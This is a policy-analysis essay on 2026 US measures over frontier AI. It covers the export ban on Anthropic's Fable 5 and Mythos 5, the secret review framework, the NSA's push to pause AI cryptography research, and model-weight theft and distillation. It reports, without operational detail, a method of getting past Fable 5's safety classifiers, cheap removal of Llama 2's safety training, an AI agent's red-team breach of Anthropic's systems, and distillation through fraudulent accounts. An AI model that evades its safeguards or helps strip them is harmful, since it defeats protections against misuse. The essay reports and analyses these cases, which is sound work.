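Press reports had described the first version of the order as a framework for the government to "vet the national security risks" of frontier models. The policy newsletter binarybreakaway (2026), in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, found no language about vetting or evaluation in the second version. It thought that Silicon Valley had probably stopped the first signing. It also thought the language was missing because the government had no methods for vetting models and vetting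 would have been politically unpopular. The newsletter overstated the difference between the versions, because the signed order still tells agencies to assess how well models can hack, though this is much narrower than a review of every risk to national security.

### How section 3 of the order works

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the rules for frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a multi-stage process.

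As a first step, Section 3(a) calls for "a classified benchmarking process" to measure models' hacking abilities and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. Agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might learn its own model's result without the public seeing the result or the test.

The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser. This moved authority towards the intelligence agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, has only a consulting role in section 3. The NSA also has conflicting interests in the results, because spies may want to use the same flaws that defenders want to fix.

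A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". This window comes before even a limited release such as Project Glasswing, so the public might wait much longer than 30 days. The order attaches confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements to the government's access. These protect the company's trade secrets, but they could also limit what officials tell the public about a dangerous model.

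Under the order, the developer and the government next choose together which trusted partners can use such a model first. Project Glasswing, by contrast, was set up by Anthropic as its own program. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners beyond the general aims of secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 may be read as authorizing a mandatory license, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. But section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model under export-control law ten days later without contradicting the order.

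Section 2 of the order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The administration wanted to give American defenders early access to these models and to know who else had them.

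The research service said the voluntary scheme could fall short if developers declined to take part, the threshold covered too few models, or 30 days was too short to find the dangers. Collecting sensitive details about frontier models on federal computers would also give hackers a new target.

### The June directive

Anthropic released its next models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, before the agencies' 1 August deadline to finish the framework. The two shared an underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. To leave a margin for error, it set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too.

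On 11 June Senator Mark Warner spoke publicly about Mythos and classified government systems, though some experts thought he overstated the threat. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. the next day. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. In *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, Chow (2026) called the ban the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

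Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a court filing by an American nonprofit, puts the compliance deadline at ninety minutes. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials described the concern only orally, as a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company complied but objected that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute set out a transparent and fair process.

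The Commerce Department partly lifted the restrictions on 26 June. Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Mythos 5, the stronger hacking tool, therefore came back before the version with more safeguards. This makes sense if officials worried mainly about who was using the models, since they could vet a short list of organizations but not the public.

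Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on the release of current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. Commerce reserved the right to bring the license requirement back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

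*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Anthropic's side of the bargain in more detail. The company would give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also tell them about serious ways around the safeguards, show them its reports on attackers before publication, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work from the previous two years, so it is hard to tell how much the directive added.

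### Why the Commerce Department acted

The best-documented cause is a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government issued the directive after learning of this method. The lifting of the controls also fits this explanation, because Commerce lifted them soon after Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says stops the method more than 99 per cent of the time. According to Baran, NSA reviewers had also raised concerns.

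But the report looks like a weak reason for such a strong measure. Anthropic says every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the report's most serious result. If so, foreigners could get elsewhere whatever the directive denied them. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding. But it also says the Commerce Department's testing center examined the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the order, and found both extraordinarily strong.

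Officials might still have had good reason to act before they knew all this. A minor way around the safeguards can be an early sign of a serious one, and Anthropic itself had predicted that someone would eventually find a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. That risk could justify a pause of a few days while experts checked, but it is a weaker justification for a pause of 18 days.

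The Amazon report also does not explain the ban on Mythos 5. That model already lacked many of Fable 5's safeguards and was available only to trusted partners, so a way around those safeguards gave the partners nothing new. Perhaps officials did not want foreigners using the underlying model at all, or they wrote the letter in a hurry and named both versions to be safe.

Wider alarm about what these models could do would explain the ban on both Mythos and Fable 5. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the Pentagon, yet it said on 26 June that, at the administration's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Anthropic's own warnings had probably added to the alarm. It had told the public that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely and that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without its safeguards, so a report that someone had got past those safeguards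 was bound to worry officials. The security researcher Peter Girnus said of the company, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Alarm does not explain the timing, however. Officials had known about Mythos since April, and Commerce lifted the controls without requiring Anthropic to make the underlying model less capable. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a more specific fear, that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the gap in Fable 5's safeguards. That would explain the haste and why the rule was based on nationality, but the report relies on anonymous sources and nobody has confirmed it.

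Some observers suspected that the administration simply wanted to punish Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models "for any lawful purpose", because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the June directive was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security.

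The suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic has some support, since Anthropic received an order with almost no notice while OpenAI received a request. But GPT-5.6 was not yet on the market, so a request was enough to delay it, whereas Fable 5 was already in use. OpenAI may also have been more willing to agree because it had just watched the government force a competitor to shut down its best models. The outcome counts against punishment as the main motive, because an administration that mostly wanted to hurt Anthropic could have kept the controls in place for longer, and the known conditions for lifting them all concern security.

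The Amazon report probably triggered the restrictions, and it had such a large effect because officials were already alarmed. The feud may have made them less willing to ask the company for a fix first, though no public evidence settles this. The rule singled out foreigners at least partly because export-control law gave Commerce no power over American users.

The 2026 episode resembles the centrifuge case more than Sputnik. In both 1960 and 2026, officials received a company's technical report when they already had legal authority to act, or thought they did, and they acted without waiting for a public disaster. The 2026 decision did not stay secret, because Anthropic had to explain to its customers why the models had stopped working.

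The reasons for the reversal are less clear than the conditions. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests. Baran reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers had objected that the ban was getting in the way of legitimate defensive work. The Next Web notes that several news outlets attributed the reversal to such criticism and to the worry that foreign rivals would catch up, but it treats this as analysis, not an official explanation.

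### The unpublished framework

The government became more secretive after it lifted the controls. On 14 July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws. Protect Democracy complained that the public had seen only a short press release, which did not name the participating companies or give the terms.

On 3 August a White House official said that the agencies had finished the framework for reviewing models on time but would not publish it. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework is not classified, unlike the benchmarks and thresholds. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. When reporters asked about the framework, the official said that documents being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

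The government avoided the rules on classification by declining to publish the framework, but anyone could still request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy did so on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It asked for the text, the list of participants, the legal basis and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not the classified benchmarks. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers do not release the code.

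Within two weeks the government handed over 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found almost all of the useful content blacked out. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. The lawsuit continued, and Protect Democracy's lead lawyer expected to agree soon on a schedule for releasing more.

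Protect Democracy called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", and in October Conner called it a "de facto" licensing system. Under a true licensing system, a company needs the government's permission to release a model. The order rejects such a system, and no published rule penalizes a company for declining review. But Commerce has made a company withdraw a model within hours and has kept the option of doing so again. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 when officials asked, and later reports said that the NSA had rejected models. "De facto licensing" therefore seems a fair description of how the largest American developers have to behave, though the unpublished text might contain limits that would make that description less accurate.

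Taking part in government testing may not protect a company from restrictions. Anthropic let the US government test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, but the Commerce Department still restricted the model three days after launch. With a published standard, developers would at least know which findings could lead to another order.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September Trump hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its other members as Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the government's consumer-protection agency;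 Scott Kupor, the head of federal personnel; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Michael had publicly attacked Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

The appointments to lead Trump's AI task force are, on their own, weak evidence of a plan to make frontier AI secret. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that Clayton, an intelligence chief, would head it alongside Ferguson, a consumer regulator, which would give the two equal standing. Clayton's role could make secrecy more likely, because his agencies routinely classify information and have much to lose if a rival gets a good hacking model. But Trump gave the task force a job that goes well beyond intelligence, including keeping America ahead in AI and consulting consumers and religious organizations.

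### Which measures lasted

The government reversed its most drastic measure quickly, but several quieter ones were still in place months later.

| Measure | Began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits its strongest hacking models to chosen organizations | April | Continued with later versions |
| Government review before release | June order; framework finished in August | Remained voluntary, with unpublished rules |
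| Ban on foreign nationals using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | Withdrawn on 30 June; Commerce may reimpose it |
| Government approval of the first users of GPT-5.6 | Late June | OpenAI planned a wider release within weeks |
| Classified test and threshold for hacking ability | Ordered in June | Remained classified |

Anthropic kept the first of these limits through several versions. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, access to Mythos 5.1 also remained limited to a small set of vetted organizations. The government now has a say in some of these decisions, since Anthropic coordinated with it on which Glasswing partners could regain access to Mythos 5.

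The June ban was imposed faster and ended sooner than any of the historical restrictions. The government acted three days after the models' release, while the quickest earlier restriction took weeks and the shortest lasted months. Anthropic ran both models on computers it controlled centrally, so one letter was enough to stop access and another to restore it. By contrast, the physicists' first pact on fission failed because one laboratory refused. Anthropic's central control would also make a longer ban easy to impose.

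The lasting secrecy of 2026 mostly concerns the government's own procedures. Fable 5 went back on sale, and scientists could still publish research on it. But outsiders could not find out how officials decide that a model is too good at hacking, or how an organization becomes a trusted partner. These limits on what people may see and study meet part of the definition of a shift to secrecy. They are based on an executive order and an unpublished framework, both of which a president can replace without Congress.

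## Can a single dangerous discovery bring secrecy?

The June 2026 measures restricted products, and customers could at least see that two models were gone. Later that year, the US government tried to stop the spread of findings about weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption, which researchers had discovered while testing new AI models. The findings might fit on a few pages. By several accounts, officials also wanted to slow the research that produced them.

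### Why encryption depends on hard problems

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) explains that the padlock in a web browser means the device has set up an encrypted connection based on mathematical puzzles. These puzzles are easy to set but very hard to solve. For example, a computer can instantly multiply two 300-digit prime numbers, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the result. RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites, online banking and email, relies on this difference in difficulty.

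Nobody has proved that such puzzles are hard. Cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts to solve them quickly have failed. Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI-powered mathematics might succeed.

Outsiders learn little from hearing that a weakness exists unless they also hear how large it is. By the usual estimate, breaking RSA-2048 takes about 2^112 steps, or some 165 million years on a machine doing a billion billion steps a second. A method that needed only 2^105 steps would be a real weakness, but the same machine would still need more than a million years. If a method halved the exponent, to 2^56, the machine would finish in under a tenth of a second.

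A general method for breaking a common cipher would be dangerous as soon as people knew about it. The maker of a single product can send out a repair when someone finds a flaw, but this method would work on every system that uses the cipher, and all their owners would have to replace it. The NSA warned in December that some devices cannot easily change the algorithms that verify their built-in software, so owners may have to buy new hardware. A new cipher also would not protect messages that adversaries have already copied. The agency says they are storing encrypted data now to decrypt when they can.

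### From private reports to a public warning

Anthropic published some of its early work on code-breaking on 28 July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview helped the company's researchers improve attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at code-breaking. The world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, new algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, and researchers could test the candidates before everyone depended on them.

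Companies were reporting other results privately. According to VandeHei, the administration and the labs had been talking since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing center that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause.

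The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Faisal's (2026) summary of that story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the NSA had spent months running its own AI tests of cryptographic standards and had closely guarded the results.

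Outsiders could only guess at any of this. On 28 November, in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, the mathematical consultant John Cook (2026) discussed rumors that labs were holding back results too dangerous to publish, and offered a reason to suspect that they weren't hiding encryption breakthroughs. Four days later the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The same day the NSA told the owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call. The cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*) that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

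The government's two notices differed in tone. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the three agencies as saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA, in its own notice, described "a significant threat". Both can be right, because the NSA was describing the discoveries together with the danger from quantum computers, and a threat can be significant without being immediate. Neither notice named an algorithm. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

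### What the companies confirmed

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the federal post-quantum standards, and the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

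The companies also confirmed much of the secrecy. They had reported the findings promptly to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep anyone from using them to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention a pause, a request from the NSA or a small coordinated team.

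Those details come from unnamed sources, and so do the best clues about how serious the findings are. According to Faisal, the Financial Times reported that private findings prompted the government's warning, rather than four papers on post-quantum cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November. The companies have since confirmed this. The newspaper also cited two people who said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, but no company has confirmed that claim. VandeHei is the source for the more alarming claim that the labs could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. Both claims could be true if the findings fall short of a practical attack but point towards one.

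### Who paused

The accounts conflict most on which companies stopped work. The Times named two companies that had received the request. VandeHei wrote three days later that it was unclear whether all the labs had complied. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News on 7 December, cites two people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request.

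The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". It is unclear whether he was responding to the NSA or reached that view himself.

| Company | What it has said publicly | What unnamed sources told reporters |
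|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It found weaknesses and restricted access to them | The NSA asked it to pause (New York Times); it has held off since October (Reuters) |
| OpenAI | The same; its chief executive supports government control of such research | The NSA asked it to pause (New York Times); managers stopped the work in mid-November (The Information) |
| Google | It did not answer Reuters | Its research came to a near standstill in November (Reuters) |

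Reuters has the most specific account, though only one of its two sources gave the October date for Anthropic's pause. That date is a little hard to reconcile with Anthropic's papers of 30 November, which described a theoretical quantum algorithm for attacking the mathematics behind the new standards. In their joint statement, the companies also used the present tense to describe testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release. Nobody has published the terms of the pause, but it may cover attempts to develop the dangerous findings further while allowing finished papers and routine tests.

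### What the NSA is considering

The reported proposals would go further than a pause. They would require clearances and a first look at significant findings, and the NSA may also limit how far commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI have already begun to limit this use with their safeguards. The agency has shared its proposals with the companies, but according to Geo News, Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

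Governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. One of Reuters' sources said that officials could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to read it. If clearances were required, companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign experts or reserve key research for Americans. The government can classify private research only if it owns, commissions or controls the work, so it would probably need contracts to impose such a requirement.

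At least one company might sign willingly. In a podcast on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking a special case. He said the government rightly gets to decide how such work proceeds and who sees what and when.

The proposed limits on users could extend well beyond cryptography. A company can keep its notes on a weakness secret, but any model able to rediscover the weakness could reveal it to outsiders. That ability is also hard to separate from general skill at mathematics, which developers want their models to have. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse such requests and watch for people trying to get around the refusals, but the developer of an open-weight model loses that control on release. Officials who want to protect a finding may therefore come to want to hold back the models that could reproduce it.

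Officials may already be holding models back. VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them. Axios gave no names, dates or reasons, so we don't know whether cryptography was involved. The "pulled back" models might include the two that Anthropic switched off in June. If officials also rejected others in private, their review is less voluntary than the formal testing framework suggests. The report is plausible, given what the government did openly in June, but it comes from one journalist with unnamed sources. VandeHei compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime but thought the government had handled the encryption problem smartly.

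### Secrecy while systems are repaired

There is a good case for keeping a method of breaking current cryptography secret for a while. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. A typical hospital or water utility has less money and expertise, and will probably take longer. If someone published the method before these organizations had switched, attackers could use it at once. Defenders would gain little, because whatever the details of the weakness, the remedy is to adopt the new standards, which the government has already told them to do.

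This argument supports hiding a result much more than it supports stopping research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to stopping it. She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to repair those systems. But she argues that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories (Goldwasser, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). If Americans slow down, an adversary may still find the same weakness, and the defenders will know less about it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement.

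The episode partly supports her, since two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months. A Reuters source said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that lag applied here, a Chinese lab could already have repeated by December what American labs reported in the summer, and secrecy would fail well before the repairs were finished. The real lag may be longer, because the work apparently takes a lot of computing power and Chinese labs have less. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks the NSA's effort is bound to fail because, as he told Reuters, "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

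The best answer to Goldwasser is the officials' fear of theft. American researchers might find a weakness that Chinese researchers would have missed, and China could then steal the result. Whether a pause helps therefore depends on whether China is more likely to steal the discovery or to make it independently, and no public evidence settles this. The separate American findings support Goldwasser's argument only slightly, because OpenAI and Anthropic have similar resources, which a Chinese lab may lack.

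A broad pause could also prevent researchers from testing new algorithms, which keeping one result secret would not. The NSA wants everyone to move quickly to new algorithms, and people can trust those algorithms only if capable researchers have tried hard to break them. Anthropic's November papers were such an attempt. Goldwasser judges that the quantum attack they propose would need astronomical resources to threaten today's systems, which is reassuring. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026), industry figures and independent experts say that controls on research would harm national security. Some critics have a commercial interest in the outcome, including Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

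A small team working with the NSA would be a compromise, since some testing could continue while few people learned the results. But because the NSA also breaks codes, it might want to keep a weakness secret even after the most important systems are safe. Neither the agency nor the companies have announced a date or a condition for ending the restrictions. If they committed to publishing once critical systems have moved to the new standards, it would be easier to believe the secrecy is temporary.

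### Why the public learned last

In this case the danger was a piece of knowledge, and nothing had visibly gone wrong. There was no victim who might go to the press, as there would be after the theft of a model or an AI-assisted attack. Officials heard about the danger because the companies that had found it chose to tell them. The public learned of it months later, from a warning whose wording and timing the government had discussed with the companies. In the cryptography disputes of the 1970s, by contrast, academics published first and the NSA had to react.

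This order of events gives officials unusual freedom. They had months to choose measures without public pressure, and they needed no new law to ask three companies for a pause. So far the secrecy is narrow. It covers some findings and perhaps a line of research, and the companies still sell their models. It is too early to say whether the secrecy will last, as it must to count as a shift to secrecy.

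The arrangement also depends on companies continuing to report what they find. If a report leads to a halt in research and the exclusion of foreign staff, a company has a reason to look less hard or report later. But a company that hides a dangerous weakness leaves its own systems exposed, and would infuriate the government if the weakness became known. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have decided that the benefits of reporting outweighed the drawbacks, but they made that decision before the NSA proposed clearances.

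## Would the theft of a model or a spying case bring secrecy?

Some of the officials who asked AI companies to pause their encryption research in 2026 reportedly feared that China might steal the results. An actual theft might lead to more restrictions. Since 2022, outsiders and one dishonest employee have obtained internal documents from AI companies, and others have used models without permission. The US government has responded with prosecution, sanctions and public warnings, but it has not made any research secret because of these cases. None of the culprits is known to have taken the weights of a leading American model, though, so it is unclear how the government would react to such a theft.

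### What a thief can take

Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the developer can't monitor how the thief uses the model or cut off access. The model's safeguards offer little protection. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the nonprofit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, says in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that his group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. But the thief gets only one model, which loses value as newer ones appear, and using it widely takes a lot of computing power. To prevent another theft, the government could set security rules for the data centers that hold weights and help companies meet them, without limiting what researchers publish.

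Stolen weights would be far more valuable if the model could do AI research by itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that China could use such a model to automate its own research and wipe out an American lead, even if China had been far behind. The scenario *AI 2027* includes a theft of this kind.

An algorithmic secret stays useful for longer than stolen weights, because a thief can use one training method to build many models. Aschenbrenner guessed that stealing American methods would help China as much as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. To stop employees from passing on such methods, a government would have to require clearances, restrict what each employee may see, and perhaps limit publication. Secrecy is therefore a more natural response to the theft of methods than to the theft of weights. But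 companies can keep such secrets without the state. Aschenbrenner points to quantitative trading firms, which protect their strategies even though an employee could give them away in an hour.

Distillation involves asking a rival's model huge numbers of questions, often through false accounts, and requires no break-in. A company can gain some of the model's abilities cheaply this way, but it has to collect new answers whenever the rival improves the model. The government can make distillation harder by requiring developers to verify customers' identities and helping them share information about suspicious accounts.

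A foreign intelligence service can also recruit an employee or plant one. An insider might take weights, methods or both, explain how the pieces fit together, and keep reporting for years. Network security does little against someone who has permission to open the files, so the useful measures are vetting, records of who opens what, and the threat of prison. A government could also bar foreign staff from sensitive work, but a citizen who needed money could still spy.

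### How well companies protect their weights

RAND, an American research institute, describes five levels of security for model weights. Each level is defined by the attackers it should keep out, as Ladish summarizes them:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals making random attempts |
| 2 | Opportunists, such as most ransomware gangs |
| 3 | Fairly well-resourced groups with no state behind them |
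| 4 | States making a moderate effort, or a top state with higher priorities elsewhere |
| 5 | The most capable states when they badly want the weights |

Level 3 should stop a group like Lapsus$, which stole data from Nvidia and source code from Microsoft in 2022. The group got into Nvidia by tricking people, without advanced hacking tools. Level 5 is much harder to reach. RAND thought the necessary research might take as long as five years, and Ladish guessed that reaching the level would take about a third of an AI company's budget. If only one company spent that much, it would fall behind its competitors, so he expects commercial incentives to get companies to Level 3 or perhaps 4.

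In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most leading developers were between Levels 2 and 3. According to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind admitted that year to being at Level 0 on a different scale, which ran from 0 to 4. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a stricter standard, roughly Level 3, for its most capable model. The standard is meant to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but not state programs that specifically target the company. Companies do not publish the details of their defenses, so it is hard to tell how much they have improved since then.

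In a test in October 2026, researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agent got in through third-party software. The agent reached some data in the sales, personnel and IT systems, including Slack messages and details of job offers. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic shut off the access the same day and said the researchers had not reached its source code or weights.

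The test is weak evidence about how well a company guards its weights, since it can protect one set of files much more tightly than its personnel records. But personnel records could also help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to recruit. China has stolen such records before, when its hackers took 22 million files from the US government's personnel agency, many of them on people with security clearances.

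### How the government responded to real cases

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its employees and board that April. It did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). Press reports revealed the breach in 2024, and no official response is publicly known. Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, was among those at the company who worried that China could have got in the same way.

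The US government prosecuted Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, for economic espionage. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. They could have helped a rival build the equipment for training models, but the charges did not concern a model's weights. Around the same time, Ding was discussing a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founding another.

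In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended the theft to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

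Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year and was ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He has appealed. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to the case, including Ding's company and an investor in start-ups. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant stakes in these entities, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Neither the prosecution nor the sanctions limited what AI researchers may see or publish.

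Distillation has drawn a much larger response. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had targeted their models for distillation. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack of 100,000 queries. Anthropic blamed three Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its restrictions.

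American officials had a strategic reason to care about distillation, which could undercut their controls on chip sales. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) explains that Chinese developers can improve their models by drawing on the abilities of American ones. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale in a memorandum. He conceded that the copies lacked the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. China's embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations, TechRadar reported.

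In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling U.S. AI models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says that the agencies thought Beijing was tacitly encouraging the practice without directing it. The agencies called for a coordinated response, including information sharing among the government, companies and allies. Although two of the three routinely handle classified information, they chose to publish the companies' names, the models they had copied and their tactics. Publishing these details helps because developers can block suspicious accounts only if they know what to look for.

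By mid-October, the government had not used its main trade blacklist against any Chinese developer over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that could help them extract the model's reasoning. Such safeguards seem to be working. A source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said they were part of the reason the Chinese developer Z.AI had missed the planned November release of its next flagship model. The safeguards probably also hinder honest researchers, some of whom edit conversations to study how a model reasons.

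Limits on access can still come too late. The advisory alleges that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5. According to CyberScoop, Kratsios had already accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 in June. If that date is right, Moonshot probably collected the model's answers in the three days between its release and withdrawal. Officials who believe this have a reason to want controls before a model goes on sale.

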